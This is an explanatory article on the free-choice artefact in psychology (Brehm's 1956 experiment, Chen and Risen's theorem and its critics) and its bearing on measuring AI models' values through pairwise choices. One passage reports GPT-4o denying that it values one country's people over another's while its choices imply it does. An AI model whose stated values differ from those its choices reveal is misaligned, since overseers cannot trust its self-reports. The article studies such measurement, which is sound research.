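# The free-choice artefact and the measurement of AI models' values by pairwise choice

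## What is a free-choice experiment, and what has it to do with AI models?

In a free-choice experiment, people rate a set of options, choose between two of them, and then rate the options again. Social psychologists have used this method since the 1950s to test whether choosing something makes people like it more. They have repeatedly found that the chosen option's rating rises and the rejected option's rating falls. Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that ratings can move apart in this way even when people's preferences haven't changed, because the choice reveals something that the first rating missed. This movement in ratings without a change in preferences is called the free-choice artefact.

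The problem now extends beyond psychology. Researchers who study the values of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often ask a model to choose between two outcomes, and repeat this for many pairs. If they also ask the model to rate the outcomes, they have the data needed for a free-choice experiment, whether or not they meant to run one.

### Brehm's experiment

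Jack Brehm reported the first experiment of this kind in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota. His participants were 225 female students who believed they were helping with consumer research. Each student first inspected eight articles worth roughly $15 to $30 each, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio. She then rated how desirable each one was to her by marking a line, which Brehm scored from 1 to 8.

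The second stage looked like payment. The experimenter told the student that she would receive one of the eight articles, but that there were not enough of the popular ones to go round, so she could only choose between two that a random list had picked for her. In fact Brehm picked the pair from her own ratings. One article always stood fairly high, at around 5, 6 or 7. The other stood either close behind it or two to three points lower. When she had chosen, the experimenter put the article back in its box, tied the box with string and placed it with her belongings, so that she would think of the matter as settled. (She did not get to keep it. Brehm explained the deception at the end, and only two or three students resented it.)

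In the third stage, with the articles out of sight, the student rated all eight again. This time she received the scales one at a time, which made it harder to repeat her first answers from memory. Just before this second rating, every student had read four invented research reports, each giving good and bad points of an article. For about half of the choosers, the reports covered the two articles they had chosen between, because Brehm also wanted to know whether new information would help people justify a choice. He found no clear sign that it did.

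Another 30 students made no choice and received an article as a gift. This tested the rival explanation that people come to like a thing because they own it.

### Measuring the movement

The usual measure of the result is the spread: the gap between the two ratings after the choice, minus the same gap before it. If C stands for the rating of the chosen option, R for that of the rejected one, and the numbers 1 and 2 for the first and second rating, then

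spread = (C₂ − R₂) − (C₁ − R₁).

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, write it as the change in the chosen option's rating minus the change in the rejected option's, (C₂ − C₁) − (R₂ − R₁), which is the same sum in another order.

Spread measures how far the ratings of two options move relative to each other after a person chooses between them. For example, Maria rates a lamp and a radio 6 points each, chooses the lamp, and later rates the lamp 7 and the radio 5. The gap, which is the lamp's rating minus the radio's, has grown from 0 to 2, so the spread is 2. If she had first rated the lamp 5 and the radio 6, still chosen the lamp, and later rated both 6, the gap would have gone from −1 to 0. The spread would then be 1, although she never rated the lamp above the radio. If both ratings had dropped by a point, the spread would be zero.

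In Brehm's data, students who chose between two close articles, and read reports about other ones, gave average first ratings of 6.19 to the article they chose and 5.23 to the one they rejected. The first then rose by 0.20 and the second fell by 0.66, a spread of 0.86. Brehm made one adjustment to such figures. Ratings near the end of a scale tend to drift back toward the middle when people give them a second time, so he estimated the drift from articles that had played no part in the choice, and subtracted it. The adjusted results were these:

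| Pair offered | Reports covered the pair | Students | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | No | 27 | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Far apart | No | 33 | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close | Yes | 27 | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Far apart | Yes | 30 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Every spread except the last differs reliably from zero. Brehm's own table shows them with a minus sign, as reductions in "dissonance". After the same adjustment, the gift's rating neither rose nor fell, so ownership alone does not account for the rise in the chosen article's rating. The table leaves out 48 students who chose the article they had first rated lower. Brehm checked that their absence could not explain his main results. The table also leaves out 30 students who, by an oversight, had to choose between two articles of much the same kind.

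### Two explanations

Brehm designed the study to test the theory of cognitive dissonance, which his adviser Leon Festinger was then developing. According to the theory, pieces of knowledge that do not fit together produce an unpleasant tension, which people try to get rid of. A choice between two good things almost inevitably creates such a misfit. Someone who has taken the lamp still knows what was attractive about the radio and what was wrong with the lamp, and these are reasons against her choice. The choice is hard to take back once the box is tied up, but her opinions are easier to change, so she comes to think better of the lamp and worse of the radio. The theory also implies that this spread should grow as the two options come closer in appeal, because a nearly equal alternative gives her more reasons against her choice. Brehm's figures show a larger spread for closer pairs in both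 halves of the table, though the difference was statistically reliable only among the students who read about the pair.

The 30 students with similar articles also let him test dissonance against another explanation, that people merely dislike being torn between two things. A toaster and a sandwich grill are hard to choose between, but they share most of their merits, so choosing one means giving up little. Among students with a close pair, 88 percent of those choosing between similar articles reported some conflict, compared with 63 percent of the rest. But only 27 percent of those with similar articles shifted their ratings in the predicted direction, compared with 59 percent of the rest. This favours dissonance over conflict, but only slightly, since just eleven students had a pair that was both close and similar.

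In 1967 Daryl Bem offered a different account, called self-perception theory. He argued that people do not fully know what they like by introspection, and work some of it out by watching what they do, much as an onlooker would. Asked a second time about the lamp, Maria remembers that she took it and concludes that she must like it rather well. Her ratings move apart just as dissonance theory predicts, but Bem's explanation does not require her to feel any tension or justify her choice. It requires only a record of the choice and the habit of treating one's choices as evidence about oneself. This makes it easier to apply to a language model than dissonance theory, because a model can have a record of its earlier answers whether or not it can feel discomfort.

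### Free, forced and assigned choice

In a free-choice experiment, "free" means that the chooser decides which option to take. "Forced choice" refers to the answer format, in which the person must pick one option and may not declare a tie. A choice can be both free and forced, as in Brehm's experiment, where each student could take whichever article she liked but had to take one.

In an assigned choice, chance determines the outcome, but the experimenter tells the chooser that she made the choice herself. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) did this with adults. Their participants rated 80 holiday destinations and then took part in what they believed was a study of subliminal decisions. The experimenters told them that two place names would flash up for two thousandths of a second, too briefly to see, and that they should press a button for the one they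 preferred. A string of meaningless symbols flashed up instead. Two destinations appeared only after the button press, with a star over the one the participant had supposedly picked.

Such a choice cannot reflect what people already liked, which is its great advantage over Brehm's. People still rated the destinations with a star higher the second time, while ratings did not change in two other groups, where people knew a computer was choosing. Sharot and colleagues point out that either theory can explain this. Under both, ratings should change only when a person thinks she made the choice herself, either to reduce the dissonance of committing to one of two equally good places or because she thinks she has just discovered a preference.

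### What is different about a language model

A language model produces text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this process, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a range from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 70 percent chance of answering "A" and a 30 percent chance of answering "B". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 84 and 16 percent. At 0 the model gives the likelier answer practically every time. A researcher who asks only once at temperature 0 will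 therefore see "A" but cannot tell whether the underlying odds were 99 to 1 or 51 to 49. Some models do not accept the setting. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Claude API*, a guide from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that specifies a temperature.

A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds, do not change from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, the model works from its context, which is the text it has received so far, including its own earlier replies. Anthropic's *Messages*, the reference page for developers who use Claude in their own programs, calls such conversations "stateless", meaning that the program has to resend an earlier exchange for the model to take account of it. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 describe an option that avoids this by keeping the conversation on the company's servers,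 where it is deleted at most an hour after its last use.

An experimenter can have a model give its second rating with no trace of its choice, whereas Brehm could not make a student forget which article she had taken. The second rating then takes place in a fresh context, a new conversation without any of the earlier answers. In a shared context, the choice is still in the text.

### Why ask a model "A or B?"

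Researchers now commonly study what models value by asking pairwise questions. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, with "A" and "B" as the only permitted answers. A statistical model can estimate a number for each option, its fitted utility, from many such answers. A comparison makes the model trade one thing off against another, which can bring out a pattern that a direct question would not. GPT-4o, for instance, may deny valuing the people of one country above those of another, yet its choices implied a lower value for lives in the United States than for lives in China. Researchers can also ask a model to rate each option. Ratings show directly how good or bad an option is supposed to be, and they require fewer questions,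 since 500 events need only 500 ratings but form 124,750 pairs. A researcher may also want to use both methods to see whether they lead to the same values.

These are forced choices with no option of a tie, so a model's answer may have little to do with the events described. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that on close pairs some models kept answering "A", or kept answering "B", whichever event was listed under that letter. They present every pair in both orders and average the results, so that always answering "A" counts as an even split. They interpret this constant answer as the models' way of expressing indifference. Averaging improved the fit of their utilities, as that interpretation predicts, but it would also do so if a bias toward one letter outweighed a faint preference.

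A study might ask a model to rate a few hundred events, have it choose between pairs with equal ratings, ask for the ratings again and find a positive spread. The spread could be an artefact of the analysis. The choices used to sort the events into chosen and rejected carry information about the model's existing preferences, so the chosen events would be rated higher than the rejected ones the second time even if choosing had no effect. This can happen even if every question is asked in a fresh context. Alternatively, choosing an event may really raise the model's later rating of it. With fixed weights, that can happen only through the context, where the model's earlier answer is part of the text it is responding to. Such an effect is plausible, since *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports humanlike patterns of cognitive consistency in GPT-4o and finds that they depend on free choice.

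## Why do ratings move apart when no preference has changed?

### Three fruits and some stickers

Suppose a girl gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating. She is offered the apple or the banana and takes the apple. She then has to choose between the banana and the cherry. If her tastes haven't changed, it seems natural to expect her to take the banana half the time, since she rated the two alike.

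Chen and Risen argue that the answer is closer to a third. Equal ratings rarely mean exactly equal liking, because a scale has a limited number of points and people use it loosely. If the girl ranks the three fruits in some order, six orders are possible, and all six are equally likely before she chooses. Choosing the apple over the banana rules out the three orders that put the banana above the apple. The remaining orders, best fruit first, are apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The banana ranks above the cherry in only one of them. Her first choice made it more likely that the banana was one of her less-liked fruits all along, without changing how much she liked it.

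Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran almost exactly this test with stickers. Thirty children aged four rated stickers by matching them to six faces, from a straight mouth to a broad smile, until the experimenter had at least two sets of three equally rated stickers. Half the children then chose between two stickers from a set, and afterwards between the one they had rejected and the third. They took the rejected sticker 37 percent of the time. The experimenter gave the other children one of the two stickers at random, then had them choose between the one they had not received and the third. They took the one they had not received 53 percent of the time. Egan and colleagues concluded that rejecting a sticker had made the children like it less.

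But 37 percent is close to the third that fixed tastes predict, and comparing the choosers with the control group cannot show whether choosing changed their preferences. The control children had no decision to justify, but they had also given the experimenter no clue about which sticker they liked less. A sticker withheld at random is as likely to be a favourite as not, so fixed tastes predict 50 percent for these children.

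The economist Steinar Holden reached the same criticism independently. In *Testing for Cognitive Dissonance* (2008), he also repeated the experiment with 30 Norwegian children, adding a question before each first choice about whether the child liked the two stickers equally. In 112 of 141 cases the child preferred one, despite having given both the same face a little earlier, which supports the premise of the fruit argument. The choices fitted the argument less well, since the children took the rejected sticker 48 percent of the time, well above the predicted third. When Holden used stickers that the children had never rated, they took the rejected one 32 percent of the time. He suggests that stickers with the same rating differ so little that chance plays a large part in choosing between them, whereas unrated stickers differ more.

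Choice noise of this kind moves the prediction from a third towards a half. Suppose a child's liking for equally rated stickers follows a bell curve, and each choice adds fresh noise, half as wide as that curve, to the child's liking for each sticker. The child will then take the rejected sticker 37 percent of the time, which is what Egan and colleagues found. If the noise is as wide as the curve, the figure is 42 percent. Holden's 48 percent would require much more noise.

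Egan and colleagues also tested six capuchin monkeys with coloured M&M's, and fixed tastes do not fully explain the results. The monkeys took a previously rejected colour 40 percent of the time and a colour the experimenter had withheld 62 percent of the time. In one of each monkey's two control sessions, the withheld colour was the one the monkey had turned down two months before, so fixed tastes would have made the monkey less likely to take it there too. Egan and colleagues suspect that the monkeys saw the experimenter keep one sweet and assumed it was the better one.

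### Chen and Risen's theorem

The fruit argument is about a second choice. Chen and Risen extend it to second ratings, and they set out to prove it for free-choice experiments in general. They suppose that each option has a fixed value to the person, written u, and they make three assumptions:

1. Ratings follow preferences. If a person could rate an option many times, her ratings would average out at its true value, so E[r | u] = u, where r is the rating and E stands for the average.
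2. Choices follow preferences at least in part. Someone who likes one option more than another picks it more than half the time.
3. Ratings are imperfect. Someone who likes one option more than another usually rates it higher, but not always.

All three would hold under almost any account of how people choose. According to the theorem, they are enough for a free-choice experiment to show a positive spread on average, even when nobody's preferences have changed.

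To follow the proof, take a pair in which the first ratings put one option D points above the other. Call the higher one H and the lower one L, and let G be the gap between them at the second rating, again H minus L. For a person who chooses H, the spread is G − D. For a person who chooses L, the chosen option is the one that started lower, so both gaps change sign and the spread is D − G. The argument then runs as follows:

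1. Since preferences have not changed, the second gap G averages D across the whole group.
2. Some people choose H and some choose L. Because choices partly follow preferences, those who choose H like it more, relative to L, than those who choose L do.
3. Ratings follow preferences too, so G is larger on average among those who choose H. The averages of the two groups combine to give D, so one must lie above D and the other below it.
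4. Therefore G − D is positive on average among those who choose H, and D − G is positive on average among those who choose L. The spread is positive in both groups.

Suppose D is 1 and 75 out of 100 people choose H, which is about the usual share in such experiments. Suppose also that the second gap averages 1.4 among those 75 and −0.2 among the other 25. The average over all 100 is still 1, as the first step requires. But the spread is 0.4 among those who chose H and 1.2 among those who chose L, an average of 0.6 over all 100. The spread appears only when the analyst uses each person's choice to decide which rating to subtract from the other. An analyst who ignored the choices and compared H with L would find the same average gap both times.

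### Regression to the mean

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, trace a mistake in the proof to its first step, the claim that the second gap averages D. They show that the theorem does not hold in general, though they agree with Chen and Risen that the experiment is flawed.

That step is mistaken because the experimenter picked the pair for its first gap of D, and a gap can be that large partly by luck. If Maria rates the lamp 7 and the radio 5, she may really like the lamp two points more, or she may like it only one point more and have rated the lamp a little too high or the radio a little too low. The same luck will not usually recur, so on average the second gap is smaller than the first. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is the drift that Brehm tried to subtract from his results.

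Alós-Ferrer and Shi illustrate the consequences with a small model. One option is worth 1, 2 or 3 points to a person, with equal probability, and another is worth 2, 3 or 4. A rating usually equals the true value, but is one point too high with probability β and one point too low with the same probability. The person chooses the option she prefers with probability 1 − ε, and tosses a coin if she values both equally. This model meets all three of Chen and Risen's assumptions.

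Now suppose the first ratings are 0 and 5. This can only happen if the options are really worth 1 and 4, and the lower rating was 1 too low and the higher rating 1 too high. The gap between the second ratings will therefore average 3, but the proof requires it to average 5.

Their counterexample uses a less extreme gap, D = 2, with the second option rated above the first. Here the second gap averages 2/(1 + β). With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.67. About 88 percent of people choose the higher-rated option, and their second gap averages 1.70. Among the other 12 percent it averages 1.43. People who choose the higher-rated option do have the larger gap, as the second step of the proof requires, but even their gap is below 2. Their spread averages −0.30 and that of the others 0.57, so the overall spread is −0.20. Adding up the four pairs of ratings that produce a gap of 2 gives the general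 result for this model:

expected spread = −2β(1 − 2β)(1 − 2ε) / (1 − β²).

This is negative for every amount of noise that the model allows (β below a quarter and ε below a half), because noise can move a gap by at most two points. A first gap of 2 can occur when there is no true preference, but never when the true preference is the opposite one. A choice therefore has little chance of correcting the first ratings, while regression still shrinks the gap.

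The same slip appears in one of Chen and Risen's informal examples. Their imaginary friend Beth ranks Rocky Road seventh among fifteen ice creams and Chocolate Chip ninth. They suggest that, before anyone knows which she would choose, she is as likely to move Rocky Road up to fifth and Chocolate Chip down to eleventh in a later ranking as she is to swap the two. Alós-Ferrer and Shi object that her later ranking is a noisy copy of her true ranking, not of her first one. If gaps tend to shrink, the swap is more likely.

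Chen and Risen saw part of the problem. In their appendix they call the first step a simplification that "will not hold strictly", and they let the average second gap fall short of D by R. They then make the weaker claim that people who choose will show more spread than people who only rate twice, whose gap changes by −R. If the gap does shrink, the repaired proof works, and the spread averages more than −R among those who choose H and more than R among those who choose L.

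Alós-Ferrer and Shi reply that even this weaker claim can fail. In their example, a person has rated the same two options equally. The second option is worth more on average, so it tends to be rated higher the next time, and the gap grows, contrary to the appendix's assumption that it shrinks. If choices are noisy enough, choosers then show less spread than the control group. This refutes the weaker claim as a general theorem, but it matters little in practice, because when the first ratings are equal, neither option is the higher-rated one, and an analyst who labelled them at random would find no average spread in the control group.

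The theorem does hold when the first ratings are equal. Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that the expected spread is then positive, provided that equal ratings do not guarantee exactly equal liking and that the noise in the two ratings and the choice is independent. With D = 0 there is no first gap to shrink, so the spread is the second rating of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Say Maria rates the lamp and the radio 6 each, but likes the lamp one point more and would choose it 80 percent of the time. Her second ratings will favour the lamp by one point on average, whichever she chose. The spread therefore averages +1 when she chooses the lamp and −1 when she chooses the radio, which gives an overall average of 0.6. The expected spread is zero for a person who likes both options equally and positive for everyone else, so the group's expected average is positive.

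### How large is the false spread?

Regression and sorting have opposite effects, and a model with normal distributions (bell curves) shows how they balance. Suppose the options' true values have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2. Each rating is an option's true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. When choosing, the person takes the option with more appeal, which is its true value plus fresh noise, also with a standard deviation of 1. All the noise is independent. Nothing in the model depends on whether a person or a language model gives the ratings.

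Only differences within a pair matter. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent quantities add, so the true gap between two options has variance t² = 4 + 4 = 8, the rating noise in the gap has variance s² = 1 + 1 = 2, and the choice noise has variance c² = 2.

A first gap of D is evidence about the true gap, but noisy evidence. Given D, the true gap follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, where

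m = D·t²/(t² + s²) = 0.8D and v = t²s²/(t² + s²) = 1.6.

So a gap of 2 in the first ratings suggests a true gap of about 1.6. At the moment of choice, the gap in appeal also averages m, but choice noise raises its variance to v + c² = 3.6. The person chooses the higher-rated option with probability Φ(a), where a = m/√(v + c²) and Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a.

The second gap averages m rather than D, a change of m − D. This counts as it stands for those who choose H and with the opposite sign for those who choose L, so it contributes (m − D)(2Φ(a) − 1) to the expected spread. Sorting contributes the rest. Among those who choose H, the true gap exceeds m by an average of vφ(a)/(Φ(a)√(v + c²)), where φ(a) is the height of the bell curve at a. Multiplying by the share who choose H gives vφ(a)/√(v + c²). Those who choose L have true gaps that fall short of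 m, and this adds the same amount again. Altogether,

expected spread = (m − D)(2Φ(a) − 1) + 2vφ(a)/√(v + c²).

| First gap D | Choose the higher-rated option | From regression | From sorting | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00 | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 66% | −0.07 | +0.62 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 80% | −0.24 | +0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 90% | −0.48 | +0.30 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 95% | −0.73 | +0.16 | −0.56 |

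(Because of rounding, the last column can differ from the sum of the two before it by 0.01.)

Equally rated options move apart by two thirds of a point although every preference in the model is fixed. The false spread reaches zero when the first ratings differ by about 2.6 points, and it is negative for larger gaps. This crossing point depends on the noise. In Alós-Ferrer and Shi's largest simulation, where ratings ran from 1 to 19 and rating errors were at most one point, the spread was already negative at a gap of 2. Two points is a small part of that scale, but what matters is how large the gap is compared with the errors.

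Under the formula, the false spread grows with rating noise and shrinks with choice noise. At D = 0, halving the rating noise to a standard deviation of 0.5 cuts the false spread from 0.67 to 0.24, and doubling it to 2 raises the spread to 1.30. Without rating noise, equal ratings would mean equal liking, so a choice would add no information about which item was liked more. Without choice noise, the false spread would be 1.01, and with a choice-noise standard deviation of 2 it would be 0.41. If choices were pure chance, the false spread would vanish, which is why an assigned choice like the one Sharot and colleagues used is free of the artefact.

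### Why it disappears over all pairs

Suppose the experimenter ignores the first ratings and offers people pairs drawn at random. The analyst still sorts the options into chosen and rejected, but the expected spread is now exactly zero. For any pair, let T be the true gap, chosen minus rejected. In each set of ratings, the gap is T plus some noise. If the noise in both sets is unrelated to the choice, both gaps average T, so the difference between them averages zero.

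Picking closely rated pairs upsets this balance. It holds the first gap near zero, whatever T is, while the second gap is still centred on T. Since people tend to choose what they like, T is positive on average, so the ratings appear to move apart. The free-choice artefact needs both the selection of closely rated pairs and the sorting by choice. If the analyst tossed a coin to decide which option to call "chosen", the movements in the two directions would cancel out.

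Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, give another proof of the cancellation that does not assume people have a true ranking. They assume only that a person's two rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping the two rankings then leaves the expected spread unchanged, but it also reverses the sign of every spread, so the expected spread must be zero. The proof holds whether everyone chooses between the same two objects, fixed in advance, such as a toaster and a hairdryer, or the experimenter draws two positions in the ranking at random for each person.

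They illustrate the balance with a simulated person who ranks twelve objects. She starts from her true ranking and flips a weighted coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. After each head she swaps two neighbouring objects at random, and she stops at the first tail. If the experimenter always offers the objects she has just ranked sixth and seventh, the expected spread is 0.70 places, and if he always offers the first and twelfth, it is −1.03. The expected spreads of all 66 pairs of positions add up to exactly zero. In the normal model, too, nearly three in five random pairs have a first gap below 2.6 and a positive expected spread, and the negative expected spreads of the rest cancel these out.

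The cancellation fails if the noise is not independent. For example, Maria might be in the mood for music when she chooses the radio and when she gives the second rating, but not when she gives the first. Her ratings will then move towards the radio, even if the experimenter fixed the pair in advance and choosing had no effect on her.

Ratings can also move apart if the second measurement is more accurate than the first. Selinger and Tapp consider a person whose tastes stay fixed but who thinks harder about two objects because she has had to choose between them. In the most extreme case, her first ranking of fifteen objects is completely random, while her choice and her second ranking are perfectly accurate. The spread then averages 16/3, or about 5.3 places, over all pairs. In a random ranking, the object she prefers is on average no higher than the other, so the true gap appears only in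 the second ranking.

### Hard choices and easy ones

Izuma and Murayama tested the argument by simulating a free-choice experiment. Each run had ten simulated participants and 80 items whose true scores never changed. The program added random noise to the true scores to produce first ratings on a ten-point scale, then paired items that had received the same rating. It added fresh noise for the choice and again for the second ratings. By their description, the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 and the noise was half as large, as in the table above. They ran the experiment 10,000 times.

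On average, the chosen items received higher second ratings than the rejected ones. Most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating when the items were attractive, and from a rise in the chosen item's rating when they were unattractive. Regression to the mean explains the difference. If the average item in the normal model is worth 5.5 points and a person rates two items 7, both are probably a little overrated, with an expected true value of 6.7. Sorting them by choice moves the expected second ratings about a third of a point either side of 6.7, to 7.04 for the chosen item and 6.36 for the rejected one. The chosen item's rating therefore hardly changes, while the rejected item's falls by 0.64. For two items rated 4, the expected second ratings are 4.64 and 3.96, so almost all the change is in the chosen item's rating.

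Similarly, in Brehm's close pairs, which his students had rated fairly high, the rejected article's rating fell by more than the chosen article's rating rose.

Izuma and Murayama also varied the amount of noise. More choice noise always made the false spread smaller, as in the formula. More rating noise increased the spread up to a point and then reduced it. The formula doesn't show this later decrease, because noise in the second rating averages out. The likely cause is the ten-point scale, which has no room for extreme ratings and so squeezes them together when the noise is large.

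Easy choices, between an attractive item and an unattractive one rated more than two points lower, produced no noticeable spread, which was their most awkward result for dissonance theory. When the first ratings are far apart, an observer can already tell which item the person is likely to choose, so the choice adds almost no information. When the ratings are equal, the choice is the only sign of which item the person prefers. In the table above, as the gap grows from 0 to 4, the contribution from sorting falls from 0.67 to 0.16 and regression subtracts more.

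Dissonance theory also predicts a larger spread after hard choices, and psychologists had treated that pattern as support for the theory. Since fixed preferences produce the pattern too, we cannot use it to distinguish between the two explanations.

Brehm's adjustment for regression doesn't remove the problem. He also left out the students who chose the lower-rated article, so in the normal model the sorting among those who chose the higher-rated one remains, and it equals vφ(a)/(Φ(a)√(v + c²)). This comes to 0.46 at a first gap of 1, 0.29 at a gap of 2 and 0.17 at a gap of 3. Like his results, it is positive at every gap and larger for closer pairs. Three of his four adjusted spreads were bigger than these values, but nobody knows how noisy his students' ratings and choices were, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of his effect was real.

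Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that if fixed preferences can produce a negative spread as easily as a positive one, decades of almost uniformly positive results probably reflect a real choice effect, unless psychologists left the negative results unpublished. This argument would be strong if experimenters had offered people pairs at all distances, but they favoured close pairs, for which the false spread is positive. Chen and Risen also found a positive spread in people who ranked the items twice before choosing, so the choice could not have caused it.

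## How does the control group separate the artefact from real change?

Psychologists knew long before Chen and Risen that ratings can change without any choice, and many ran a control group to allow for this. Its members rated or ranked the options twice but never chose between the two options under study. Some did nothing in between, some chose between unrelated things, and some received one of the options as a gift. Such a group shows how far ratings change through regression to the mean or from owning an option. It cannot measure the effect of sorting the options into chosen and rejected, because its members never chose between them.

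### Who is missing from the comparison

Researchers could not calculate a spread for people who had neither chosen nor rejected anything, so they usually measured how far the option with the higher first rating moved away from the other one. In the main group, this measure equals the spread for people who chose the higher-rated option, but it has the opposite sign for people who chose the lower-rated one. Researchers therefore excluded those who chose the lower-rated option. Chen and Risen put the share of people excluded at about a quarter on average. It was 21 percent in Brehm's experiment and 36 percent in a 2001 study by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues, who compared people with and without amnesia.

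A control group also contains people who would have chosen the option they first rated lower, but the researcher can't identify them, so they stay in. In the earlier example, 100 people's first ratings differ by 1 point. The gap between their second ratings averages 1.4 among the 75 who choose the higher-rated option and −0.2 among the 25 who don't. If the researcher drops those 25, the main group's average gap grows by 0.4. In a control group of 100 people with the same tastes, the gap still averages 1. The researcher would attribute the 0.4 difference to choosing, although all of it comes from dropping the 25 people.

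Critics had complained about these exclusions since the 1960s, mostly on statistical grounds. Keeping everyone in both groups would remove the bias but hide much of any real effect. If choosing really widened the gap between the chosen and rejected options by one point, the higher-rated option would gain a point on the other among the 75 people who chose it and lose a point among the 25 who didn't. The average gain would be only half a point.

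Lieberman and colleagues used a more careful design. Each participant ranked two sets of art prints but chose between prints from only one set, and the other set served as the control. If someone chose a print they had ranked lower, the researchers assumed that the same person would have done so in the control set too. Chen and Risen object that such a reversal shows how the person feels about those two prints, not that the person has a general tendency to reverse rankings.

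### Can the artefact be estimated instead?

Another approach is to calculate how large the artefact should be and check whether the observed effect exceeds it. Chen did this for second choices in a 2008 working paper, using the fruit argument to show that people with fixed tastes should turn down the same option twice 66.7 percent of the time. In *In pursuit of the proper null*, Sagarin and Skowronski (2009) argued that this baseline is too high because it ignores noise in choices. With a lower baseline, a real effect of choosing could account for more of the observed result.

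They add that the baseline requires transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry must prefer the apple to the cherry. Suppose one person in ten has circular preferences instead, with either direction equally likely. Anyone with circular preferences who took the apple over the banana must prefer the banana to the cherry. Among all the people who took the apple over the banana, the share who then turn down the banana for the cherry falls from 66.7 to 60 percent.

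In *Is choice a reliable predictor of choice?*, Chen and Risen (2009) had already replied to an earlier version of the criticism. They accused their critics of misunderstanding what a null hypothesis is for and how preferences are measured. They mainly argued that researchers should use experiments to control for what a choice reveals, rather than speculate about how much it matters. Sagarin and Skowronski agreed that experiments should settle the question, but thought other designs would also work. For example, if people choose between hidden objects, their choices reveal nothing about their tastes and the baseline is exactly 50 percent.

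A later sticker experiment shows why an estimate of the artefact is not enough. In *How Prevalent is Post-Decision Dissonance?*, Holden (2009) gave 43 children in Oslo choices between equally rated stickers and asked before each of the two choices whether they liked one sticker better. In the 223 cases where the child had a preference both times, the children took the third sticker over the rejected one 64.6 percent of the time. Holden reads this as no sign of dissonance, but he concedes that noise in the choices would lower the 66.7 percent expected without dissonance. If noise had lowered that figure to 58 percent, the same result would suggest a choice effect of almost seven percentage points.

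Holden doubts that the choices were so noisy, because the children had just said which sticker they preferred. He also reports Chen's argument that most evidence for noisy choices comes from options that differ slightly in some objective way, such as two levers that deliver different amounts of food. Neither argument includes a measurement of the noise in these children's choices.

### Moving the choice to the end

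Chen and Risen's own control group measures the artefact directly. Its members make the same choice as everyone else, but only after they have given both sets of ratings. Selinger and Tapp describe it as the usual experiment with its last two stages swapped. In Chen and Risen's first study, which used rankings in place of ratings, the two groups went through these steps:

| Step | Rate-choose-rate | Rate-rate-choose |
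|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank 15 art prints | Rank 15 art prints |
| 2 | Choose between the prints just ranked 7th and 9th, and within five pairs of new prints | Choose within six pairs of new prints |
| 3 | Rank the 15 prints again | Rank the 15 prints again |
| 4 | Choose within six pairs of new prints | Choose between the prints first ranked 7th and 9th, and within five pairs of new prints |

The choices between new prints were fillers, which meant that participants in both groups did the same kind of task between the two rankings and made twelve choices in all. The fillers also helped disguise the critical choice, which was always the second in its set of six. Chen and Risen told participants only that some prints might or might not come up again.

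The reason for subtracting one group's spread from the other's is simple. If choosing has no effect, the two rankings and the choice are three separate readings of the same preferences, each with its own noise. Taking the choice last instead of second changes none of them. Selinger and Tapp compare such people to computer programs that print random variations on a true ranking. Both groups then have the same expected spread, because the researcher selects the pair from the first ranking and sorts it by choice in both. If choosing does have an effect, it adds to the spread only where the choice came before the second ranking. Therefore

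choice effect = spread in rate-choose-rate − spread in rate-rate-choose.

In the normal model of the previous section, two equally rated options move apart by 0.67 points in either order. If choosing itself added 0.30, the spread would be 0.97 in the ordinary order and still 0.67 in the control, and subtracting the second from the first would recover the 0.30. The researcher doesn't need to know how noisy the ratings and choices are. The subtraction also doesn't depend on Chen and Risen's theorem, which fails in general. Where regression makes the false spread negative, it is negative in both groups and still cancels.

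Researchers must pick the pair from the first ranking in both groups. If they picked the control pair from the second ranking, they would keep the second gap small and let the first gap vary. The artefact would then change sign, and the options would appear to move closer together.

### Two experiments with art prints

In Study 1, 80 students at the University of Chicago ranked postcard-sized prints by artists such as Monet, Kandinsky and Chagall from the one they most wanted to own to the one they least wanted to own. Chen and Risen asked them to choose carefully, because each would receive one of their chosen prints as a full-sized poster. In Study 2, another 100 students made just two choices, one after each ranking. One was the critical choice and the other was between a Monet and a Van Gogh.

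The table gives the average spread, in places moved, with the number of people in brackets.

| | Rate-choose-rate | Rate-rate-choose |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, everyone | 2.20 (40) | 1.75 (40) |
| Chose the print ranked 7th | 1.36 (28) | 1.14 (29) |
| Chose the print ranked 9th | 4.17 (12) | 3.36 (11) |
| Study 2, everyone | 1.94 (50) | 0.94 (50) |
| Chose the print ranked 7th | 1.31 (39) | 0.61 (38) |
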